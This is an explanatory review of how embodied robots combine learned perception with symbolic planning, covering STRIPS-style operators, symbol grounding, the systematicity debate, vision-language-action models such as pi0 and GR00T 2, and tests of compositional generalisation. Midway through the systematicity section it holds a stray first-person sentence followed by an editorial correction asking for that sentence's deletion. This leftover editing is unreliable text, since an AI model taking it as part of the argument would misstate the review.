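# Combining learned perception with abstract reasoning in embodied agents: neuro-symbolic systems, grounded language models and compositional generalisation

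## Background: learning from trials and reasoning from knowledge

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated body that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts to change them. Engineers have two main ways to decide what it does next. They can train a neural network on practice runs or recorded examples to produce suitable movements, or they can describe the world in symbols ("the cup is on the table") and have a search program find actions that lead to a goal. Trained networks handle camera images and contact with real objects well, but they often fail at tasks that only recombine skills they have already learned. Search programs can readily combine known actions in new ways, but someone has to supply the symbols and connect them to the camera images. Neuro-symbolic systems and many robots that run on language models are attempts to combine both abilities.

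Suppose a household robot has practised wiping a table and emptying a bin, and does both reliably. Its owner now tells it to fetch the eraser from the bin, wipe the table with it and put it back. Most of the movements resemble ones the robot has practised, but it has never combined them this way. In training, wiping began with a cloth already in the gripper, and emptying the bin meant lifting it and tipping everything out. When the robot sees the bin, all its training inclines it to tip out the contents, including the eraser.

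A person can do this without practice, by reasoning from a few facts and general knowledge of what each action requires and changes. The eraser is in the bin, so the bin has to be open before the person can reach in. They have to hold the eraser to wipe with it, and still be holding it when they put it back.

### Policies and practice

A policy is a function that takes what the agent observes and returns an action. For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image and the joint angles, and the action a small displacement of the gripper. The policy runs several times a second. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, such as one point for a clean table, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and each recording is called a demonstration. Training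 then pushes the policy towards the action the person took in each recorded situation. Both methods score the policy on the practised tasks and give no credit for keeping "grip the object" separate from "tip the bin", so the network may or may not learn parts it can reuse.

A skill is a short reusable behaviour, such as picking up a named object, with conditions for when it can begin and when it ends. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that a skill can run a hand-written controller, a motion planner or a learned policy, so a planner can organise learned skills.

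Two kinds of large network are common in recent work. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of the kitchen, for example, it might output "The eraser is in the bin." A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements, so it is a policy with a language input. An agent that runs on a VLA alone is end-to-end, meaning that a learned network maps observations to actions with no explicit symbolic planner in between. Quartey argues that learned policies in general widen what a robot can do but "provide weak guarantees about what will happen and why".

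### Facts, operators and plans

The symbolic approach starts by throwing most of the scene away. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of objects, such as In(x, y). Fill in the objects and the result is a fact: In(eraser, bin). The symbolic state s is the set of all facts that currently hold, and anything missing from the set counts as false. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which are the facts it requires, and its effects, which are the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. When the preconditions hold in s, applying the operator gives the next state:

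s′ = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

*Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) gives this rule in its formal definition of a planning task, which consists of predicates, actions, objects, a starting state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where every goal fact holds. Most researchers write the task in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and pass it to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan.

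Here is the rule at work on the eraser. Suppose the bin is open, so that

s = {In(eraser, bin), Open(bin), HandEmpty, Dirty(table)}

and the operator Pick(eraser, bin) has these parts:

- preconditions: In(eraser, bin), Open(bin), HandEmpty
- deleted facts: In(eraser, bin), HandEmpty
- added fact: Holding(eraser)

All three preconditions are in s, so the action applies. Removing the two deleted facts leaves {Open(bin), Dirty(table)}, and adding the new one gives

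s′ = {Open(bin), Dirty(table), Holding(eraser)}

A Wipe operator that requires Holding(eraser) can now replace Dirty(table) with Clean(table), and a PutIn operator can restore In(eraser, bin) and HandEmpty. If the bin were closed, the planner would add an Open action at the start. Nobody had to rehearse the sequence, because each operator's requirements don't depend on any particular chore.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes an early use of this format in a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot's planner, STRIPS, stored each operator as a precondition, a delete list and an add list. In the paper's worked example, the robot is in room R1, a box is in the adjacent room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal, searching for an operator that adds the missing fact, and finds "push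 an object through a door". That operator requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, which becomes a new subgoal, and "go through a door" achieves it. The resulting plan is to go through the door and then push the box back. The system could also replace the particular names in a finished plan with variables, so that a plan for closing one window could be reused for another.

This kind of reuse is the main attraction. Quartey gives the example of a robot asked to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. If the request also includes a vase, the robot can use the same action models with different objects filled in.

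However, the description's accuracy depends on what its author included. The update rule leaves every unmentioned fact unchanged, so if the gripper drags a banana skin out along with the eraser, the state set will not record it. Goals can also leave out part of what the owner wants. If the owner's request is written as {Clean(table), In(eraser, bin)}, it is half satisfied before the robot moves, because the eraser is already in the bin. If a cloth lies within reach and the operators allow wiping with it, the planner can clean the table with the cloth and never touch the eraser. As Quartey points out, a goal about the final state cannot express every requirement on what happens along the way. Temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "first this, then that" or "never that", can express such requirements but needs more specification. Some designers also extend the operator itself. *Symskill*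 (2025) presents a system that learns symbols and skills together. Each of its operators specifies the robot skill that carries it out and lists maintenance conditions, which must stay true throughout execution. For wiping, one such condition would be Holding(eraser).

### Connecting symbols to the world

A planner would return the same plan if "In" were replaced with "Q7" and "eraser" with "K2" throughout, because the names mean something to the person reading them but play no part in the search. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the meaning of such symbols could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the meanings in our heads. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. This would be very hard for someone who already has a first language, though codebreakers have managed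 something similar. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no language at all, which is the position of a purely symbolic system.

Harnad's proposed solution builds symbols up from the senses, starting with two kinds of representation that are not yet symbols. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what an object projects onto the sensory surface, and they suffice for judging whether two inputs look alike. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from everything they could be confused with. A name attached to such a category is an elementary symbol, and names can be combined to form further symbols. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and who is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could in principle identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad proposed using neural networks to find the distinguishing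 features.

Many robot systems follow this proposal only in part. They use a network to decide whether In(eraser, bin) is true of a camera image, then pass the answer to a planner that someone else wrote. Harnad explicitly rejected connecting a self-contained symbolic module to peripheral devices in this way, because he thought it trivialised the difficulty of picking out what the symbols refer to. His standard is demanding because he wanted a theory of the mind. A robot's owner only needs In(eraser, bin) to be true when the eraser is in the bin and false when it is not, and Pick(eraser, bin) to end with the eraser in the gripper. Even that is hard to achieve. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues note in their survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, that a plan can be correct and still fail because the symbols are too coarse for the situation. For example, In(eraser, bin) is true when the eraser is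 wedged under a wet newspaper in the bin, but an ordinary grasp will not get it out.

### The systematicity argument

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) makes the classic argument against the idea that neural networks might learn to recombine the things they recognise, which would make the planner unnecessary. ("Connectionism" was the usual name for neural-network research at the time.) Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, since any page can be learned without the rest. Real speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, in animals as well as in people. You would not expect to find a creature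 that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

A symbolic system needs almost nothing extra to do this. Its expression for the first sentence contains parts for John, for the girl and for loving, so a system that can build that expression has what it needs to build the second. In a network, the two sentences may be two patterns of activity with no part in common. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind's architecture is not a connectionist network, although networks might implement a symbolic architecture at a lower level.

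Paul Smolensky, one of their chief opponents, accepted that systematicity needed explaining and offered a mechanism. As Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, summarise it, each role and each filler of a role has its own vector, and a tensor product binds the two. Leaving the verb aside, "John loves the girl" becomes

John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved

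and the reverse becomes girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved. The ingredients are the same and the sums differ, which is what constituent structure was supposed to provide.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, challenged the logic of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Networks can implement Turing machines (with a finite tape), and Turing machines can handle sentences built from parts. The argument makes no exception for such networks, so it would wrongly rule them out too. Chalmers traced the error to their main example, a network with one node per concept, which activates the same nodes for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". In a distributed network, where each concept is a pattern over many units, the pattern for "John" can change with its place in the sentence. Chalmers added that this makes structured representation possible but does not guarantee it.

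The two camps were partly answering different questions, so I think "neither side won decisively" would be the wrong summary for a philosopher.

(Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, which is garbled and in the first person. The section continues from here.)

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that such replies leave the original question open. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what would explain systematic behaviour in a network, and never denied that a network could show it. In a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a lookup table can handle all four, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. A symbolic system can also lack one of the sentences, but only if someone writes extra rules to exclude it.

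In a robot, behaviour matters more than the explanation for it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) quotes the original paper's claim that if a network implements a symbol system, its internal states would be "irrelevant for psychological theory". That would be no practical objection to using the network in a robot. Knowing why a system behaves as it does is still useful, because nobody can test every case. Twenty objects give 380 instructions of the form "put x on y". An operator with two variables covers them all by construction, at least at the level of symbols, whereas confidence in a trained network has to come from experiments on combinations held out of training.

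### What counts as neuro-symbolic

Almost any robot with a neural network and a few named actions could be called neuro-symbolic, so a strict definition helps. Mättas, Järv and Tammet (2026), in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, set two conditions. The system must contain explicit symbolic structures with defined semantics, such as logical rules, executable programs or plans. The procedures that work on those structures must take a direct part in training or inference, for instance by constraining or checking the network's output. Looking up documents, calling tools and reasoning step by step in ordinary language count only if they produce something that a program can execute or check.

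Suppose a language model answers the eraser request with three sentences of advice and a VLA acts on each in turn. The system fails the test because no procedure with fixed rules processes those sentences. It would pass if the same model wrote the goal in PDDL and a classical planner found a plan to reach it.

Ugur and colleagues sort robots by how the neural and symbolic parts meet, and distinguish four types:

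- **Intertwined:** the network produces what the symbolic part runs on. It may learn to recognise predicates that an engineer chose, learn the preconditions and effects of operators, discover new symbols from the robot's experience, or write a whole program.
- **Coupled:** both parts keep their own job and combine or support each other's outputs. In one system a symbolic component lists the safe actions and a network picks among them; in others a network predicts which motions are feasible and so shortens the planner's search.
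- **Translation:** one form turns into the other. Researchers have converted trained policies into decision trees or finite-state machines that people can inspect and verify, and have turned hand-written symbolic policies into networks that practice then refines.
- **Non-uniform:** one of the two parts is missing or incomplete. The survey puts RT-2, a VLA from Google DeepMind, here, because it takes in language and produces actions without any engine for manipulating symbols.

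The two surveys define neuro-symbolic systems differently. In SayCan, a language model proposes skills and a learned value function estimates how feasible each one is. Ugur and colleagues count this as a balanced coupling of neural and symbolic parts. That is doubtful under the stricter definition of Mättas and colleagues, because although SayCan's skills have names, learned models both propose them and assess their feasibility. RT-2 falls outside the stricter definition altogether, although it appears in a survey of neuro-symbolic robotics. Comparisons between "neuro-symbolic" and "end-to-end" robots therefore depend a good deal on which definition is used to classify them.

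Ugur and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet introduced an integrated robot architecture that makes full use of both parts. *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics in the Age of Foundational Models* (2026), by the organisers of a workshop at the ICDL conference, also describes such methods as relatively unexplored in robotics. It identifies the bottleneck as the lack of a reliable automatic procedure for producing the symbols and rules that a given task needs.

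## Models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) needs no predicates or operators. It has to learn whatever the robot needs to know about erasers and bins from training, partly from recorded demonstrations and partly from the web images and text used to train the vision-language model (VLM) inside it.

### From a request to a movement

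π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a useful one to follow step by step because several later systems build on it. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe its design. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the eraser". The model receives that sentence, two or three camera images and the robot's joint angles. An encoder turns each image into a row of vectors in the format that the VLM uses for words, so the images and the instruction form one long sequence. The VLM, PaliGemma, has 3 billion parameters and processes this sequence layer by layer.

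In π0, PaliGemma's internal features go to a second network, the action expert, instead of being used to produce text. The action expert has 300 million parameters. The robot's movement can therefore depend on anything those features contain, such as where the eraser is in the image. The action expert outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions, which lasts one second at the model's top rate of 50 actions a second.

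RT-2 and other early VLAs had no action expert. They divided movements into numbered steps and produced the numbers one after another, as a language model produces words. Black and colleagues report that highly dexterous tasks are a major challenge for such models.

### Flow matching

Flow matching trains the action expert to turn random numbers into movements, so different random numbers can lead to different movements. The simpler method, training it to predict the demonstrated movement and penalising the squared error, goes wrong when there are several good movements. If half the demonstrators reach into the bin from the left and half from the right, the prediction with the smallest average error is halfway between, and the gripper hits the rim.

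Training starts with a demonstrated chunk A and an equally long list of random numbers ε, the noise. A number τ between 0 and 1 sets how the two are blended:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network v receives the blend along with the observation o (the images, instruction and joint angles). Its output should be the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration, so the loss is

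L = E ‖ v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

where E is the average over demonstrations and noise. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their own rule for generating movements only works with A − ε.)

When the robot runs, there is no demonstration. The model starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the direction the network gives:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v(A^τ, o)

For example, if the correct displacement is 2 cm and the noise is −1, the direction is 2 − (−1) = 3, and ten steps of 0.3 lead from −1 to 2. When two different reaches would both work, the direction is at first a compromise between them, then turns towards one as the blend comes to resemble it. The VLM processes the images once per chunk, and only the action expert runs ten times.

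### What web training carries over

Black and colleagues trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Their own recordings covered 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, and an open dataset added recordings from 22 robots. They then trained the model on a smaller, carefully selected set of demonstrations. They used both sets because good demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so a robot trained only on their demonstrations gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

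Even so, 10,000 hours contains only a small share of the objects, words and rooms that a household robot could encounter, and the web contains far more. Researchers hope that a VLM's features for an unfamiliar eraser will resemble those for objects the robot has already handled, so that a learned grasp will also work on the eraser.

Physical Intelligence went further in this direction with *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which used only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes. In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from other robots, laboratory tasks, and web images with captions, questions or object locations. The finished model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. This is good evidence for the mixture as a whole, but it does not show how much the web data contributed. The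 earlier π0 project compared π0 with a model that had no web pretraining, but that model had 470 million parameters and π0 had 3.3 billion, so size could explain part of any difference.

Tests that change one thing at a time show weaker generalisation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO-100, a collection of simulated household tasks, and ran ten of the tasks 50 times each. The model succeeded in 85% of runs with the original instructions and in 73% with paraphrases. On one task, it succeeded in 90% of runs when told to "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", but in only 32% when told to "switch the stove on and set the moka pot on the stove". A new background and camera angle cut the ten-task average to 28%, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data had too little variety in viewpoint. Much of what PaliGemma learned from the web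 did not transfer to the robot's movements after fine-tuning on a narrow set of scenes and sentences.

NVIDIA has since turned to video of people at work. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced its GR00T 2 model in November 2026, and *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports the results. The first GR00T, from 2025, was a VLA with a VLM and an action network, much like π0. GR00T 2 is a "world action model", in which one network predicts future camera images and robot actions together. A video of someone fitting a part into a slot shows what happens next, so it can train the network to predict images even though it contains no joint commands. NVIDIA used about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, compared with 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots and 10,000 hours of people using a hand-held gripper. As the amount of human video grew, average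 progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

On 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations. Five demonstrations per task, less than three minutes of data, raised this to 95%. The 40% is hard to interpret because a task can be new to one robot and still appear in the human video or in another robot's recordings. Physical Intelligence has a similar result for the model introduced in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after training on folding only with much smaller ones. Both results are about moving a known task to a new body, which is a separate ability from recombining known skills.

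Google DeepMind's recent models control a wider range of movement. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a model that controls a robot from feet to fingertips, but *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the model's dexterity still lagged. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) listed dexterity among the successor's improvements.

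Developers still expect to fine-tune models for practical work. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload their own data and adapt the company's latest models to each application.

### Producing a plan before moving

A request such as "clean the kitchen" takes many minutes to carry out, and a one-second chunk of movement is a small part of that. π0.5 therefore works in two steps. Given the observation o and the request ℓ, it first produces a short piece of text ℓ̂ that describes the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces a chunk of actions a for that subtask. Black and colleagues write this as

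π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The same network chooses subtasks, which it expresses as text, and generates the movements to carry them out. The text changes less often than the movement. The two tasks can learn from different data. Web examples and people who talk the robot through a chore help with choosing subtasks, and recordings from other robots help with carrying them out.

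The first factor on the right contains ℓ̂ but not ℓ, so the movement depends on the original request only through the subtask text. If the owner asks the robot to wipe the table with the eraser and the subtask is "wipe the table", the instruction to use the eraser is lost. The model also has no procedure for checking that a subtask is possible. A classical planner would not output Pick(eraser, bin) while the bin was closed, because Open(bin) is a precondition, whereas a VLA has only its training to prevent this error.

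Other designs use two networks. In Hi Robot, a 2025 system from Physical Intelligence, a VLM issues subtasks in ordinary language to a separate VLA. NVIDIA has paired GR00T 2 with a higher-level reasoning model that plans and checks the work, while GR00T 2 moves the robot and recovers from slips. 易 reports 97 or 98 successes in 100 attempts at assembling each of three kinds of toy. Google also has a separate model for the upper level. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes its uses as understanding video, coordinating tools and organising several robots.

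### When the plan and the movement disagree

A model can write a correct plan and still make the wrong movement. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a robot has to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. The model's text correctly names the soup as the next object to pick up, but the gripper closes on the cream cheese. Such mismatches are possible because training rewards the text for matching the annotated plan and the actions for matching the demonstration, but has no term for whether the actions achieve what the text describes. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested a model on the same ten tasks, its plans were correct every time, and most failures came from the movement.

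To build that model, the researchers used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to divide the LIBERO demonstration videos into steps and describe each step in a sentence. They checked these descriptions by hand, then fine-tuned π0 to produce a running plan that lists all the steps, the finished steps and the next step. A marker in the output switches the model between text and movement.

Their remedy, SEAL, works while the robot is running and needs no further training. After each new plan step, the model generates ten candidate movement sequences, and each runs in its own copy of the simulator until the model is due to produce text again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then compares the scene at the start of the whole task with the scene at the end of each sequence, and returns 1 if the plan step has been achieved and 0 if not. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

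The success rates below are percentages over 50 runs per task, for models fine-tuned on LIBERO-100. The first five rows use the same ten tasks. The last row covers 13 new combinations, such as putting orange juice and butter in the basket after training on each with other items.

| Test | π0 | π0 with plans | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Instruction rephrased | 73 | 86 | 95 |
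| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects added or swapped | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations | 16 | 38 | 53 |

Plans alone more than doubled success on the new combinations. They probably help because each step in a new plan, such as picking up the butter, resembles a training instruction, even though the whole request does not. They did not improve success with the new camera angle, where the difficulty did not come from the instruction.

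Some individual results do not follow the average. With "put both the milk and the butter in the basket", plain π0 succeeded in 24% of runs, the version with plans in 0%, and SEAL in 4%. Checking can only choose among the ten candidates, so it cannot help when all of them are bad. The amount of training data also mattered, although scores did not rise steadily with it. On two of the combinations, SEAL scored 32% and 0% when the model had been fine-tuned on ten tasks, 10% and 4% with an intermediate dataset, and 82% and 60% with the full LIBERO-100.

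SEAL's advantage over plans alone depends on unusually accurate prediction, since it tests candidates in the same simulator that scores the final result. A robot in a kitchen would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the room, and errors in either would let bad movements through. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly about whether the gripper is holding an object. The 15-point gain on new combinations is best read as what checking could add if prediction were nearly perfect.

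### Reasoning only during training

Checking and planning also take time. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 147 milliseconds per step with one candidate and 347 with ten, while a single query to GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds in the background. General-purpose models are even slower when they control a robot themselves. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a robot benchmark, but took 18.56 seconds per inference, while a fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 124 milliseconds.

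Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, asked whether a robot could get the benefit of reasoning during training and then do without the reasoning itself. Their method, Latent Semantic Scaffolding, starts with 500 recordings of people adjusting a bottle. A Gemini model divides each recording into phases (approach, grip, rotate, withdraw) and explains the physical cause and effect in each one. A frozen language encoder turns every explanation into a vector e. Training then adds a second term to the usual flow-matching loss:

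L = L_flow + 0.1 · average of [1 − cos(g(z), e)]

Here z is the network's internal vector for a short stretch of movement, and g is a small network that converts z to the same format as e. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so this term pushes the features for gripping towards the explanation of gripping. After training, the engineers discard g and the language encoder, so the policy that runs on the robot is no larger or slower than it would be without this term.

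Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on 50 simulated robot demonstrations per task and measured success over 100 runs (in per cent):

| Extra training stage | Adjust bottle | Shake bottle | Move can beside pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 34 | 9.1 |
| Human recordings only | 79 | 45 | 20 |
| With one explanation per recording | 85 | 39 | 19 |
| With one explanation per phase | 90 | 54 | 26 |

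The human recordings account for about half or more of the total improvement. The fair way to measure the explanations' effect is to compare the second row with the last, which gives differences of 11, 9 and 6 points. With 100 runs per figure, the 9- and 6-point differences could easily be due to chance. The shaking and moving tasks were new only to the explanation stage, because the robot still received 50 demonstrations of each.

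The comparisons on the bottle-adjusting task are more informative about the mechanism. Success was 71% when the explanation was an extra language input and 74% when the network had to predict its text, both below the 79% for human recordings alone. Replacing the explanations with the plain instruction text gave 58%, so not every text target added to the loss helps.

This method improves the features that guide a movement, but it cannot work out a new order of steps when the robot finds the bin closed. It would therefore not replace planning, even if the gains hold up on real robots. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up replanning in exchange for speed.

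### Remembering what has left view

After an eraser is put in a bin and the lid closes, new camera images no longer show it. A symbolic planner still has a record of where it is, because In(eraser, bin) stays in the state set until an action deletes it. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) have no equivalent record. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) lists how many recent images several models receive: one for OpenVLA, two for Octo, six for RT-1 and 16 for RoboVLMs.

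Their benchmark has 90 simulated tasks, 80 of which require memory. In one, the robot sees a coloured cube, which then disappears, and has to pick the matching colour from several. Others involve counting blinks, copying a traced shape, or testing several objects without testing any twice. The remaining ten are controls that keep the relevant information in view.

The benchmark separates a task's length from its demand on memory, because even a short task can depend on something the robot can no longer see, while a long one can be easy if everything stays visible. Cherepanov and colleagues measure the "information gap", the time from when a clue disappears to when the robot must begin acting on it. In 28 tasks the gap is longer than 16 observations, which is only 1.6 seconds at the benchmark's rate of ten per second. A task with a gap of zero can still require memory, since the robot may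 have to remember the clue while it acts.

π0.5 was fine-tuned on 14 of the tasks, using current images and the gripper's current position, orientation and state, but no history. It succeeded in 21% of runs on average. A policy with no record of the past can only guess at a hidden colour, so this figure is a baseline for models with memory. Success was lower on the longer tasks, but length alone may not be the cause, because those tasks also involved different types of memory and the robot carried out each chunk of actions without new observations partway through.

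Adding memory seems to help. *MemoryVLA* (2025) describes a VLA that stores past visual details and more abstract features. On five tasks from the benchmark's older version, the model beat the previous best by 11.8% on average and by 41% on a shell game, in which the robot must recall which cup hides a ball. Those results come from the best of the checkpoints tested during training, so they may overstate the model's performance. NVIDIA's RoboTTT takes a more direct approach and uses a longer history. Docca describes its record of images and movements as about a thousand times longer than those of the leading policies, which would extend a window of a second or two to roughly half an hour.

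## Whether trained models can recombine what they have learned

Unlike an operator with variables, a trained model is not guaranteed to handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. To test for it with four cubes and four plates, for example, researchers train the model on some of the cube-plate pairings, making sure that every cube and every plate appears at least once, and then test it on the rest.

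A model's score on held-out pairings is hard to interpret unless the model can handle each part separately. If a robot has never managed to grip a wine bottle, its failure to put the bottle on the stove is not evidence about recombination. Researchers therefore compare success on held-out pairings with success on trained ones. They also need to know what the training data contained, which is easy for a small network trained from scratch but nearly impossible for a model trained on web data.

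### Tests with made-up languages

The best-known test of this kind is text-only. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "jump twice and walk left", each paired with the sequence of actions it stands for. Recurrent networks, the usual language models of the time, trained on a random 80% of the commands and got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in phrases of every kind, and tested them on phrases such as "jump twice". The best network got about 1% right. When they held out phrases with "turn left" in the same way, the score was about 90%. Left turns also occur in the action sequences for "walk left" and many other commands, so the training data still included them in combination with other actions.

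Grounded SCAN, which Laura Ruis and colleagues published in 2020, moved the test to a grid where an agent has to walk to a named object. Their baseline network got about 98% of commands right on a random split. It got about 24% right when the target was a red square, after training with other red objects and squares of other colours as targets, but never a red square. It got none right when the target lay to the south-west. Training had included no targets in that direction, though it had included walking south and walking west.

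In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network directly to recombine what it learns, using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode presents a new miniature language, a few examples of it, and questions about new combinations. The trained network answered about 82% of questions correctly in a language it had not seen, and 25 people given the same task scored about 81%. The network still failed on SCAN commands whose answers were longer than any in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* argues that the method works, if at all, only under a very restricted training set-up. Goodale and Mascarenhas's objection also applies, because the network practises giving systematic answers in every episode, so its success doesn't explain why people are systematic.

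Large language models have since done well on SCAN's longer commands. Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) reached 99.7% accuracy by giving an OpenAI model 14 examples and prompting it to break each command into parts. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 16%. In 2025 Yusuke Sakai and colleagues asked 36 language models to write sentences that used given words in a given order, and the best model followed the order about 75% of the time. Neither study is a held-out test in Lake and Baroni's sense, because SCAN has been on the public web since 2018 and outsiders cannot check what the models were trained on.

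### Four colour pairs out of sixteen

Robot researchers have more control, at least over the demonstrations they use for fine-tuning. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) put one cube and one plate in each of four colours on a simulated table. Each instruction names a cube and the plate to put it on, which gives 16 possible pairings. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each of the four same-colour pairings and held out the other 12.

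They fine-tuned three VLAs on these demonstrations: π0, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. After ordinary full fine-tuning, which updates all the main networks, the models succeeded in 98.8% to 100% of runs on the four trained pairings and in 1.1% to 8.4% on the other 12. A second benchmark added a button to press at the end, and each item came in two colours. Each demonstration used only red items or only blue ones, and the models succeeded in 0.3% to 1.1% of runs on the six mixed combinations.

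These training sets make recombination unusually hard to learn. The cube and plate always matched in colour, and each cube started in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate. The 200 recordings therefore fit three rules equally well: "put the cube on the plate named in the instruction", "put it on the plate of the same colour", and "put it on the plate it started beside". A person would use the named plate because they already know what instructions are for. The experiment tests whether a VLA's pretraining supplies that knowledge and whether it survives fine-tuning.

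The same researchers also ran a less lopsided test on LIBERO-Goal, ten simulated tasks that share one scene. Six of the ten are pick-and-place tasks, which put a bowl in three different places and a wine bottle in two, so the object alone does not settle the destination. They tested published models, without further training, on five new pairings such as "put the wine bottle on the stove":

| Model | Six trained pairings (%) | Five new pairings (%) |
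|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 |

π0.5 can evidently recombine to some extent, though its success on individual pairings ranged from 22% to 79%. Its failures were often competent performances of the wrong task. In one run it picked up the wine bottle as instructed and put it on the rack, where the bottle had gone in training. In 38% of its runs it completed a trained task with the right object and the wrong destination. π0 more often did the reverse, and in another 38% of its runs it completed none of the tasks at all.

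### The vision shortcut

In many demonstrations, the camera image alone is enough to predict the robot's next action, so a network can fit the data without using the instruction. Researchers call this a vision shortcut. In the cube test, the opening image shows all four cubes, so the model has to use the instruction to choose one. But every training example with the blue cube in the gripper ends with that cube on the blue plate. Yang and colleagues observed the resulting error on a real robot after ordinary fine-tuning. Instructed to put the blue cube on the green plate, the robot picked up the correct cube but put it on the blue plate.

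The most direct evidence comes from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on four sets of LIBERO tasks with the instructions deleted. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of the open-source OpenVLA, still succeeded in 69.1% of runs, compared with 97.1% when it had instructions. π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 51.7% and π0 from 94.2% to 18.5%. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks begin in the same scene, none of the models got much above 10% without instructions, about what choosing a task at random would give. High scores on the other three sets are therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions.

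Fang and colleagues then kept the familiar scenes and gave the robots 50 other instructions that could be carried out there. π0.5 followed the instruction in 13.2% of runs and performed the scene's original training task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. This benchmark is harder than a pure test of recombination, because some instructions name objects that the fine-tuning data never showed or showed only in the background. But inability to handle the objects explains only part of the failures, since π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4% when the researchers removed the original task's object from one group of scenes and left the instructions unchanged.

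They describe the conflict with Bayes' rule. For an action a, image o and instruction ℓ,

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o)

The first factor is how likely the action is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. If fine-tuning has made "towards the rack" 99 times as likely as "towards the stove" in a given scene, the instruction has to fit "towards the stove" more than 99 times as well to make it the more likely action.

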